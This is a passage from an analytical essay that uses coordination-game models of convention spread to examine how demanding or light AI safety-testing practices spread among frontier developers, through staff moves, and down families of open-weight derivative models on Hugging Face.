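| Best reply | A developer tightens its tests when enough partners do, and loosens them when enough partners do | Dated contracts with evaluators, the access they give, and a map of who deals with whom |
| Copy-the-best | A developer follows the most profitable company it can see, even if its own partners test differently | Earnings and testing costs by company, and what managers knew about them |
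| Common shock | Developers with no ties to each other change together, and a change at one company leads nowhere | Dates of decisions compared with dates of accidents, accords and laws |
| Shared evaluators and staff | Companies that share an evaluator adopt the same detailed methods | Evaluators' client lists, full test protocols, and staff histories |

Reversals would be especially informative, because almost every explanation predicts that developers tighten their tests after a frightening year. If one company then quietly cut its evaluators' access and only the companies that dealt with it did the same, a common shock would be a poor explanation. The pilots at OpenAI could provide such evidence when they end, if the company and its assessors publish the terms of any arrangement that follows.

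Laws that cover only some developers offer another opportunity to test for copying. New York's RAISE Act covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If similar companies just below that threshold adopted the required practices, the law could not be the direct cause, although they might be responding to covered competitors, to customers or to the prospect of growing past the threshold. The comparison would be more convincing among smaller developers, which each deal with a few firms. The leading companies all watch one another, so no group of them is unaffected by the others.

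### The leading developers and the model

The record supports the earlier doubt that Ellison's circle applies to the leading developers. Nearly all of them can see each other's announcements the same day, so the small-population version of the model, in which everyone interacts with everyone, fits better.

Unlike players in the model, who see what their neighbours do, developers mostly see what their neighbours announce. Suppose one of six developers hears the other five promise demanding tests. It expects to earn 90 by joining them, but if only two keep their word, it earns 42, when light tests would have earned it 72. Announcements can therefore draw a company into demanding testing, but it may well leave once it learns what the others are doing. External audits would help even if they found no danger in any AI model, because they would let each company check that the others had kept their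 promises.

Developers also depart from Ellison's model by talking before they act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a standards body for weeks before the public heard of it, and the six signatories of the accord agreed on their deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Such talks allow developers to adopt demanding tests together, but if they control the standards body, they may be tempted to write a standard that all of them already meet.

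Finally, the law is changing developers' payoffs as testing practices spread. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The European Union's code of practice adds expectations about outside evaluation, including the 20 business days of access mentioned earlier. These rules already affect behaviour. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit California's law and the European code, a documented reason for adoption unrelated to copying a rival.

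Most of these duties concern the less demanding practices. A company can publish a framework and report its accidents while its own staff do all the testing. Illinois's SB 315 goes further. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. As with the penalties considered earlier, whether such laws make demanding tests the better choice depends on how much a developer loses by testing lightly. In New York a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. A fine of that size would matter little compared with a delayed release. The threat of losing government customers, or of a stricter law after the next accident, probably matters more.

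SB 53 also helps researchers study how practices spread. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The stated reason may not be the real one, but researchers will have a dated explanation whenever a developer materially loosens its framework.

### Which convention does the record resemble?

Publishing a framework has become a convention among the leading developers, but a developer can follow it and still test lightly. Outside testing before release is also common, although the developer usually decides what the testers see and for how long. The industry at the end of 2026 is therefore still close to all-A, with two companies trying out parts of B.

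Anthropic is the further along of the two. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six evaluators with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and METR has already published an uncomfortable finding based on extensive private data. But even Anthropic's written policy requires a full external review only if a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests one. Anthropic could therefore end most of its current arrangement without breaking that policy.

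In the running game, two developers running demanding tests in a group of six would each earn 26, and could earn 76 by going back to light tests. Both have kept their demanding tests so far, which suggests that public pressure, the accord or plans for the future have changed the payoffs, or that a few months are too short for either company to have reconsidered. The auditors due by 31 December could move the whole group to demanding tests at once if nearly all of the audits are thorough. As the count for six developers showed, two thin audits would be enough to bring the others back to light tests.

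## When staff move and developers choose their partners

The players on Ellison's circle never change neighbours, so a demanding tester whose neighbour lapses can only bear the loss or lower its own standard. A real developer can also end the contract and find another partner, and its employees can leave for another developer. Changing partners changes whose choices determine a developer's payoff, whereas an employee's move leaves both companies' partners the same but brings the new employer knowledge of how the old one tests its models.

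### Moving to where others test carefully

In Ely's model, as Weidenholzer describes it, players choose best replies and can also choose between two places. Each player interacts with everyone in the same place and earns the average payoff from those interactions. A player who is alone earns less than they would under either convention. For AI developers, a place might be a group of companies that rely on one another's test results.

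Suppose 21 developers are all in one place and all test lightly (A). One of them mistakenly adopts demanding tests (B) and moves to the empty place. It does badly there on its own, but the next developer to reconsider can join it, test demandingly and earn 90 instead of 80. The others follow, so a single mistake moves everyone from A to B. Returning to A takes six mistakes, as in the model where everyone deals with everyone. B is therefore the long-run convention, even though developers choose best replies and A is risk-dominant. Neighbours of a light tester move away from it here, instead of switching to light tests as they would on the circle.

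Oechssler, whose work Weidenholzer also discusses, found that players who start with random choices are more likely to reach the efficient practice if they begin in many small groups. Suppose each of the 20 developers in the running game picks A or B by coin toss. A single group of 20 has only about a 2% chance of starting with enough Bs to be certain of reaching all-B. The chance that at least one group starts that way is 28% with five groups of four and 94% with ten pairs. One such group is enough, because everyone else then moves there.

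Anwar limits how many players each place can hold. Suppose there are 40 developers and two places, each with room for 32. Once one place adopts demanding tests (B), it fills up, and the eight developers who can't get in keep testing lightly (A). It takes about ten mistakes to undo B in the full place, but when everyone plays A, it takes only about six to establish B in a place with eight occupants. Both practices therefore persist in the long run. If each place has room for only 24, undoing B takes about seven mistakes and establishing it takes about eleven, so A prevails in both places. With the payoffs of the running game, the practices coexist only if one place can hold more than 70% of all developers.

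A shortage of evaluators might impose a limit like this. A small organisation such as Apollo Research can't place teams inside many companies at once. If evaluators could serve only half of the industry, Anwar's result would predict light testing even among the developers they served. But evaluators can hire more staff and new organisations can enter the field, so capacity is less fixed than in the model.

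### Paying for each partner

Companies usually add or drop partners one at a time instead of moving everything at once. Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005) model this by letting players choose their links and pay for each one. They found that cheap links lead to the risk-dominant practice and expensive links to the efficient one. In the version Weidenholzer presents, players earn payoffs only from links they set up themselves, and they add these payoffs together instead of averaging them. In the running game, B prevails when a link costs more than

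80 + 60 − 90 = 50

When a link costs exactly 50, a light tester gains 30 from each light partner and 10 from each demanding one, so it links to everyone. A demanding tester gains 40 from each demanding partner but would lose 40 on a light one, so it links only to other demanding testers. If half of the other developers use each practice, both types of tester earn an average of 20 per potential partner. A higher cost favours demanding testing.

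| Cost of a link | Light testers link to | Demanding testers link to | Critical share of A | Long-run convention in a large population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Everyone | Everyone | 0.3 | A |
| 30 | Everyone | Demanding testers | 0.375 | A |
| 50 | Everyone | Demanding testers | 0.5 | Neither clearly favoured |
| 70 | Light testers | Demanding testers | 0.67 | B |

Cheap links lead to A and free movement leads to B, even though the two seem similar. Weidenholzer traces the difference to whether players average their payoffs or add them up. On average, a developer gets 90 with one demanding partner and 80 with 20 light partners, so it does better with the demanding one. If payoffs add up, it gets 90 from the demanding partner and 1,600 from the 20 light ones, so no developer wants to give up its light partners. Revenue from customers adds up, but the benefit of comparable test results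 may depend more on what share of a developer's partners use the same tests.

Several business arrangements could count as links. Two developers that share test data must agree on terms, prepare the data and keep it out of their training sets. A developer that gives an evaluator access forms another kind of link. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the models' written-out reasoning. It also reviewed unpublished evidence about the control of AI agents and prepared a private report for each company. A customer can create a link too. For example, if a bank buys AI services only from suppliers with an external audit, a supplier pays for the audit to get the bank's business.

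Goyal and Vega-Redondo's result requires light and demanding testers to bear the same cost per link. That assumption is reasonable for the cost of negotiating a contract, but most of the cost of evaluator access falls on demanding testers. If they alone bore the link cost, any cost above 10 per link would make all-B worth less to developers than all-A. Even if both bore it, a cost of 50 is more than half of what the best partnership earns, which seems too much for an exchange of test data. Link costs therefore give little reason to expect demanding tests to spread.

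### A limited number of partners

Companies also have limited time for partnerships. In *Constrained Interactions and Social Coordination*, Staudigl and Weidenholzer (2014) limit each player to a fixed number of links. They find that B always prevails if each player can link to at most half of the others, even if links are free. With the payoffs of the running game, this limit rises to 60% of the others. A developer with five links needs only five demanding testers to earn 90 from every partner, however many other companies test lightly. The following counts are for 21 developers with free links.

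| Links allowed per developer | Mistakes from all-A to all-B | Mistakes from all-B to all-A | Long-run convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 16 | B |
| 10 | 9 | 12 | B |
| 12 | 10 | 10 | Both |
| 15 | 12 | 9 | A |
| 20 (everyone) | 14 | 6 | A |

Among six developers with two links each, two demanding testers would be enough to bring in the other four, because each of the four could earn 180 by linking to both of them, compared with 160 from two light partners. The leading developers can't really choose two partners and ignore the rest, because they compete for the same customers and an accident at one company can bring new laws for all of them. This limits how far the result applies to them, although it looks encouraging that Anthropic and OpenAI are trying out parts of the demanding practice.

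The model suits smaller companies better, and those with the fewest partners may switch first. Staudigl and Weidenholzer give an example with 101 players, two of whom can have one link each, while the others can have 2, 3 and so on up to 100. If the player with 100 links adopts B by mistake, the two players with one link can link to it and switch. There are then enough B-players for the player with two links to switch, then the player with three, and so on until everyone uses B.

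All of this assumes that a developer can link to a demanding tester without the tester's consent. *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games* (Jackson and Watts, 1999) instead requires both sides to agree to a link. Sharing test data or evaluators clearly needs such agreement. According to Weidenholzer, links in this model that subtract little from a player's payoff lead to A, while links that subtract a lot leave both conventions possible in the long run.

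Long contracts can also take away the advantage of having few partners. In another example by Staudigl and Weidenholzer, each player has two links but can change only one at a time. Suppose all the other developers in a large industry have linked to the same two demanding testers, and both lapse. Each of the others can replace only one of the two, which leaves it with one light and one demanding partner. A then earns 140 and B only 100, so everyone switches to A. Two mistakes by popular partners can just as easily move the industry from A to B, so both conventions can last. Long contracts between developers can therefore trap a company with partners that have lapsed, even though long contracts with evaluators can protect demanding tests.

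A developer may also depend on partners it didn't choose. Cui and Weidenholzer (2018), in *Lock-in through passive connections*, let players earn from the links that others make to them. Suppose a light tester earns from one light partner that it can't drop, and can choose one more partner. It earns 160 if it stays with A and chooses another light partner, but only 90 + 10 = 100 if it switches to B and chooses a demanding one. It therefore stays with A, although demanding partners are available. Switching would earn it more only if it could choose more than seven demanding partners for every light one that it can't drop.

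Cui and Weidenholzer find that A, B or a mixture can prevail in the long run, depending on the payoffs and the number of links. They give the example of local systems of measurement, which coexisted for thousands of years until countries began to adopt the metric system in a coordinated way. The planned standards body could coordinate AI developers similarly if its members agree on a demanding standard. Letting developers choose their partners may help them match one another without making them more careful. In *Endogenous neighborhood formation in a local coordination model with negative network externalities*, Fagiolo (2005) finds that players on a circle coordinate better when they can change the size of their neighbourhoods, but the two practices in that game are equally good.

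### Where safety staff have gone

Anthropic's founding partly resembles the move to an empty place in Ely's model. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several other researchers left OpenAI in 2020, partly because they worried that it was putting commercial success ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). They founded Anthropic the following year, and it later became the first developer to publish a safety framework. But Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers, so each company's testing can still affect what the other earns.

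Several later moves went in the same direction. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024, according to the newsletter Obsolete. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that several other former OpenAI staff had joined Anthropic by July 2026. Anthropic also attracts people from outside the industry. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's move from a charitable funder to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, which may matter for safety but isn't a testing job.

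The move most relevant to testing went the other way, when OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, as head of preparedness in February 2026. His team tracks catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models, including hacking and biological weapons. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes Altman calling him "by far the best candidate". If employees carry testing methods between developers, this appointment is a likely place to find an example.

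Many staff who leave are not known to have joined a competitor. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers working on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit in February 2026. In July, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company put safety and research under one executive. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes his exit as the latest in a long line of such departures. The reorganisation could give safety staff more influence over research or make them easier to overrule, and Heidecke's exit alone doesn't show which.

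A resignation can affect other developers even if the person who resigns joins none of them. On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge in public attention to the danger that followed. The resignation may have added to the pressure on the company heads who endorsed embedded evaluators a few days later.

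These cases are a poor sample of moves between developers. Reporters write about founders, team heads and people who resign publicly, but an engineer who changes employers quietly may know far more about how a particular test works. The known moves therefore suggest that safety staff have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but they can't establish how many.

### Hiring as a channel for practices

Research on other industries shows that new employees can bring their former employers' knowledge with them. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) traced this through the patents of engineers who changed companies. Knowledge was more likely to pass to the new employer if the company was less tied to its own past methods, if the engineer's expertise was far from what the company already knew, and if the engineer worked outside the company's main technical areas. Patents record inventions,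 so the study is only indirect evidence about safety tests, but it suggests that a developer new to dangerous-capability testing would learn more from hiring another developer's staff than OpenAI or Anthropic would, because they already have established methods.

Kraatz and Moore's *Executive Migration and Institutional Change* (2002) is closer to the question because it concerns an organisation's practices. It linked the arrival of presidents from other colleges to American liberal arts colleges' adoption of professional programmes. A new president has the authority to change what a college teaches, whereas a new engineer may only be able to recommend a test. But a college that already wants to change may choose a president with the right experience. Similarly, OpenAI might have hired Scandinaro because it had already decided to strengthen its tests, in which case the appointment would not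 be the only cause of any later improvement.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. The dismissals bear on how testing practices spread because part of their work connected OpenAI to other organisations. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own investigation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Balesni was also working across companies on commitments to keep advanced models monitorable.

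OpenAI says an investigation found that the people it dismissed had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, which it did not disclose. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it stated publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

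The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him only verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was part of his job. Wang says OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and its IT staff never completed her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three say Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also deny leaking concerns to the press about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model.

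Without the details of the alleged violations, outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has good reason to protect confidential information, and breaking its rules could justify dismissal even if the employee was working on safety. But a company can also apply those rules most strictly to people whose work embarrasses it. On 9 September, before the dismissals, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI that new reporting and research suggested the company may have limited an independent audit of the break-in.

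The three researchers warn in their letter that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI still works with METR, which is one of its embedded assessors. The access rules are restrictive, but a company might write such rules either to prevent leaks or to limit criticism.

The researchers also fear that the dismissals have made other employees afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may avoid legitimate contact with evaluators and other companies. That would make information harder to share, but it wouldn't help B the way harder-to-form links do in Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, by discouraging demanding testers from dealing with light ones. Frightened employees may stop telling anyone which tests work, so other developers learn less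 about practices beyond their own partners.

### Spreading knowledge or losing advocates

If developers copy the most successful company they can see, employees who move could help demanding tests spread by telling their new employer about successes at companies that aren't its partners. But safety staff usually know how a test works and how long it takes, not how much revenue it added, so most of them can't supply the comparison of earnings that copy-the-best requires.

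Their knowledge could also make demanding tests easier to adopt. If it were worth more than 20 points to every demanding tester, it would make B risk-dominant in the running game, as a reward of that size would. A single hire is unlikely to save that much, since outside checks would still delay releases.

Staff moves can also weaken testing at the companies people leave. Suppose six developers each employ ten advocates of demanding tests, and each keeps those tests only while it has at least eight advocates. If three advocates leave each of five companies and all join the sixth, the industry still has 60 advocates, but the five companies now have only seven each and switch to light tests. The sixth has 25 advocates and five light-testing partners, so its payoff from demanding tests falls from 90 to 10. Neither best-repliers nor copiers would follow its example.

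In Ely's model, by contrast, gathering in one place helps B because whole developers move and then deal only with one another. When advocates gather inside one developer, that developer keeps the same partners. A new company founded by safety staff can show that demanding tests are possible, but in the running game it can't show that they benefit a developer until some of its partners adopt them too.

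The documented moves give some support to the idea that safety staff are gathering at Anthropic, but much less to the fear that other developers have few advocates left. In July 2026, employees of several leading developers published a letter asking for tools that would help the world pace AI development (Fortune, 2026). It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz discussed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* on his blog, thezvi, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatures may be spread very unevenly across companies, and an employee can support pacing without working on tests. Still, OpenAI has begun to admit embedded evaluators despite losing several prominent safety staff.

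The evidence that staff who changed jobs have carried demanding tests from one developer to another is weaker still. No company in the cases described here is known to have adopted a test because a new employee brought it. Similarities between unpublished methods would be more informative than similarities between public frameworks, which anyone can read. If OpenAI began using details of Anthropic's private test protocols soon after Scandinaro arrived, and companies without such a hire did not, that would be good evidence that testing practices spread through hiring.

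## What open-weight derivatives inherit

Many people who release AI models have never trained one from scratch. They start from a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further on new examples (fine-tuning), attach a small trained add-on (an adapter), compress it to run on cheaper machines (quantization) or merge it with another model. The result is a **derivative model**, or fork, which others can modify in turn.

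*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps lines of descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's language model Granite 3.1 has 146 descendants. Eighteen derive directly from it, five by fine-tuning and the rest by compression. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own, but the family spans five generations. Some families on the site span nearly 40 generations.

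### A poor fit for the circle

Ellison's players hold fixed positions in a network where neighbours influence each other. Between a parent model and its derivatives, almost all the influence goes from parent to derivative. The maker of a derivative can read about the parent's tests and repeat them, but the parent's developer may not know that the derivative exists. If the maker drops a test, the parent's developer has no reason to drop it too, but people who build on the derivative start from a model that nobody has put through that test.

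The population also keeps growing. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the number of models on its site nearly doubled in 2025, to more than two million. According to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research, Alibaba's Qwen models alone had 151,448 derivatives by the summer of 2026 and gained roughly 180 to 210 more each day. Ellison's players reconsider their choices repeatedly, whereas the maker of a derivative may choose only once, when uploading it.

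The payoffs differ even more. In the running game, a developer gains from demanding tests only if enough neighbours use them too, but the payoff to a derivative's maker often doesn't depend on how the parent's developer tests. Suppose testing a derivative costs its maker 5 points and customers pay 3 points more for a tested model. The maker then loses 2 points by testing, whatever the parent's developer did, so this is not a coordination game and there is no critical share.

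A well-tested parent model could even discourage testing of its derivatives. Suppose customers would pay 8 points more for a tested derivative if the parent were untested, but only 3 more if the parent came with good results, because they assume those results also cover the derivative. The maker then tests only when the parent's developer has not. This is the pattern of Chicken, and here it would result from the customers' mistake, since the parent's results don't cover the altered model.

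The maker of a derivative can copy the parent model's weights, licence and documentation in minutes, but not its developer's contract with an outside evaluator. Light testing (A) can pass from each model to its derivatives if makers rerun the published tests, but each maker has to arrange demanding testing (B) afresh.

### What passes from parent to child

No study has traced a testing practice down these family trees, but Laufer and colleagues traced licences and documentation. They compared licences in 320,065 parent-child pairs and found that 15% of the pairs had different ones. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on the terms. When the licence of a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became one of two standard licences with no such provisions.

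Derivatives also had shorter model cards, the pages on which makers describe a model, its uses and its risks. On average, a derivative's card was about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that software wrote at least part of the text.

Restrictions on use fade much faster than licences in general. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, audited 2,142,823 repositories on Hugging Face and found that the public evidence of such restrictions halved with every 1.31 steps of derivation. Beyond seven generations, at least 80% of descendants lacked enough public evidence to determine which restrictions applied to them. This probably differs from the 15% figure because most licences on the site are permissive, so many of the links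 that Laufer and colleagues counted had no restrictions that could disappear.

A small calculation shows how such losses add up. Suppose each generation keeps a practice with probability 0.8, and no maker takes it up again once an ancestor has dropped it. The expected share of *n*th-generation derivatives that still have the practice is 0.8^n, so after five generations it is

0.8^5 = 0.33

The next table sets this beside the rates implied by the two studies, on the assumption that the same rate applies at every step.

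| Share that still has the trait after | 1 generation | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative practice, kept with probability 0.8 | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% | 33% |
| Same licence as the parent, kept with probability 0.85 | 85% | 72% | 61% | 52% | 44% |
| Evidence of use restrictions, halving every 1.31 steps | 59% | 35% | 20% | 12% | 7% |

Testing practices may well fade faster than licences or restrictions. A developer can keep a licence with one line of text and restate a restriction in a paragraph, but keeping a testing practice means running the tests again on the new model.

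The fifth generation matters less than the table might suggest, because few people use models that far down. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads go to models with two or more rounds of derivation. For most users of derivatives, the first step away from the original developer therefore matters most.

A single maker can also have much more influence than the average. If the maker of one of the two Granite children that have derivatives of their own drops a test, every model descended from that child starts without it. The third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-modify versions of other developers' models. If an intermediary like Unsloth changed what it tests or documents, the change could reach far more models than one by a typical maker.

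Inheritance may not explain all of this. Laufer and colleagues found that two derivatives of the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. If derivatives were copies of their parent with random errors, each would resemble the parent more than the other derivative. The developers of these derivatives are probably responding to the same pressures, such as a market that favours English or a tool that fills in the model card.

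### A test result stays with the parent

A developer who makes a derivative and copies all of the parent model's documentation, including its test results, still has no test results for the derivative. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) states more generally that a safety evaluation covers one specific artifact, and that nothing ensures anyone evaluates its derivatives before people use them.

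The gap matters because modifying a model can change how safely it behaves, even when the maker doesn't intend it to. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) ran the same public tests on original models and on modified versions published by other people. In one family of small models, the modified versions were less safe on average, though at least one was safer than the original. In another family, average safety did not fall, but the modified versions refused more harmless requests. An original model's test results, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence of how safe its modified versions are.

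A single quick retest also doesn't establish whether a fine-tuned model is as safe as its parent. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a model that looked safer than its parent on one benchmark and less safe on another, so a developer who wanted a favourable result could pick the test that gave one. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that results varied among models whose fine-tuning differed only in the random starting point.

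Few makers report anything about safety at all. Han and Takahashi searched the model cards of derivatives for any explicit safety aim or measure.

| Parent model | Derivatives | Cards that mention a safety aim or measure |
|---|---|---|
| Four small models (1 to 2 billion parameters) | 2,688 | 147 (5.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 | 324 (9.7%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 12 (9.1%) |

These figures probably overstate how many makers report safety *tests*, because they also count cards that say the maker deliberately removed safeguards. But some makers may test without saying so, and the search used keywords and an AI judge, which could have missed relevant cards.

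Popular models look much better documented. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found safety-specific fields for 75.2% of them. They used a looser standard than Han and Takahashi, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the gap between parent models and their derivatives. But within the 500, documentation depended on who made the model and hardly at all on how often it was downloaded. If users rewarded makers for documenting safety, one would expect the most popular models to have more safety documentation.

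Copying the most successful developers might not help. In a study of 7,902 Hugging Face projects, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues found that projects that reported evaluations were also much more likely to document risks, but that high performers on the site's largest competitive leaderboard were less accountable. A newcomer who imitated the leaders would pick up their disclosure habits along with their methods. Leaderboard rank isn't the same as earnings, but it is far easier to see, and it may be the payoff that matters to a hobbyist.

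The original developers rarely publish tests of how their models behave after modification. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with published safety tests of versions the developer had deliberately altered. The other developers may have run such tests privately, but that would not help someone building a derivative who needs the results.

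### Testing by default

Thousands of makers published model cards in the same format because their software generated the cards automatically and they left them there. A tool that ran a set of safety tests after every modification and added the results to the card could spread testing in the same way.

Suppose such tools test a share *d* of the derivatives in each generation, whatever the parent's practice was, and the remaining makers keep the practice with probability 0.8 as before. Then

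share in the next generation = d + (1 − d) × 0.8 × share in this one

| Share tested by default (d) | Tested in generation 1 | Tested in generation 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 33% | 0% |
| 25% | 85% | 65% | 63% |
| 50% | 90% | 84% | 83% |
| 90% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Without defaults, the practice dies out. If tools run the tests by default on half of all derivatives, it levels off at five in six, because the tools add tested models in every generation, whether or not earlier models were tested. That share may be too high, because the calculation assumes that makers who use the tools are no different from the rest. Those who would skip tests anyway may also be the ones who avoid the tools or switch the default off.

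A developer that keeps control of the weights can test fine-tuned models before customers use them. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reproduces a log from OpenAI's service for fine-tuning its closed models. The service enabled a new model only after usage-policy evaluations were complete, so the customer didn't have to choose to test. For open weights, the nearest equivalents are optional. *SafeTune* (2026) is a software library for measuring and repairing changes in safety after fine-tuning. It is sensibly intended for the person who did the fine-tuning, who is best placed to do both, but someone who isn't worried about safety has little reason to install it.

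Hosting platforms could reach more makers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that oversight of open weights actually happens on platforms, because the developer's own controls aren't passed on with the model. A platform could test each upload and display the results even if the maker hadn't asked for them. Casper and colleagues explain why no platform can yet test thousands of models thoroughly. The models differ in design, new ones arrive constantly, and the tests that matter most, which examine how a model behaves after further modification, cost the most to run.

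Default tests would therefore be light, at least at first. They would give derivatives a minimum level of testing, but not the outside scrutiny that defines the demanding practice. They could also do some harm if users mistook an automatic pass for a thorough check.

Under the European Union's code of practice, as Tse and colleagues describe it, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its legal provider, with duties of their own, once the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Most fine-tuning is too modest to qualify, so the rule doesn't affect the great majority of derivatives.

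### Do untested derivatives weaken testing at the top?

Derivatives could also influence leading developers through the market. If customers can get nearly the same service from an untested derivative, a leading developer that delays a release for outside checks may lose business to it.

In the running game, the effect of derivatives on a developer would depend on their share of its dealings, not their number. A demanding tester with five equal partners can keep its standard if one of them tests lightly, since that partner's 20% share is below the critical 30%. Now suppose untested derivatives make up 20% of its dealings and the five partners split the rest equally, at 16% each. The derivatives alone wouldn't change the developer's best reply, but if one partner also tests lightly, the light share rises to 36% and light testing becomes the best reply.

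Light testing can also spread through the way developers assess risk. Many people judge an open release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what is already available. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning and recommend only light measures, such as simplified evaluation, for releases well below the frontier. This makes sense for any one model, but each capable model released without much testing raises the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each add one percentage point to the chance of a serious misuse, and the limit for a single release is two points, all ten pass while the total rises by ten points. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

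They also give reasons for *stricter* testing of open weights. Because users can remove safeguards and nobody can recall a released model, they would count an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Leading developers have little excuse for lighter testing on marginal-risk grounds anyway, since their newest models are more capable than anything people can download.

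Direct evidence of an upward effect is lacking. OpenAI's clause about rival releases concerns other leading developers, not the makers of derivatives, and none of the company policies described earlier cites untested derivatives as a reason for lighter tests. Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, is a counterexample, because it chose to test more before publishing even though it was surrounded by untested derivatives. In August 2026 it cited the risk of misuse when it released GLM-5.3 in stages, with vetted security partners evaluating the model first, wider access following, and the full weights coming only after safety evaluations were complete. This account comes from a framework that Z.AI helped to write, so it may be flattering.

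There seems to be better evidence that developers have little incentive to improve safety than that they are in a race to the bottom. Casper and colleagues judge that private developers currently have limited reason to build robust safeguards for open-weight models, because anyone determined enough can undo them. Such a developer might skimp on safety work even if it never lost a customer to a derivative.

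### What open weights do for outside testing

With open weights, outside evaluators also don't depend on the developer for access. Anyone with enough computing power can test the model for as long as they like, inspect its internal workings and publish what they find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this wider pool of evaluators among the benefits of open release. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

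Tests of open-weight models are also easier to repeat, because a downloaded file doesn't change and two groups can be sure that they tested the same thing. Users of closed models have no such assurance. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine providers and found none for which an outsider could fully match a published safety evaluation to the model version that customers were using. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that comparing open and closed models is hard in both directions, because researchers can examine open weights in ways that closed models don't permit, while closed developers may run internal evaluations that nobody outside can repeat.

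Free access alone doesn't favour demanding testers, because outsiders can examine a lightly tested model just as easily. It favours them only if what outsiders find lowers light testers' payoff by more than 20 points in the running game, the same threshold as for a fine. If a developer's users never read the evaluations, its payoff wouldn't fall.

Outside tests of open weights also come too late to stop a model's release. Their results can warn people about the model, but copies stay in circulation regardless. Staged release, as with GLM-5.3, addresses part of this problem by giving chosen evaluators access first. Legal risk also hinders outside testing. According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers don't consistently protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and some put legal or technical barriers in the way of testing their safeguards.

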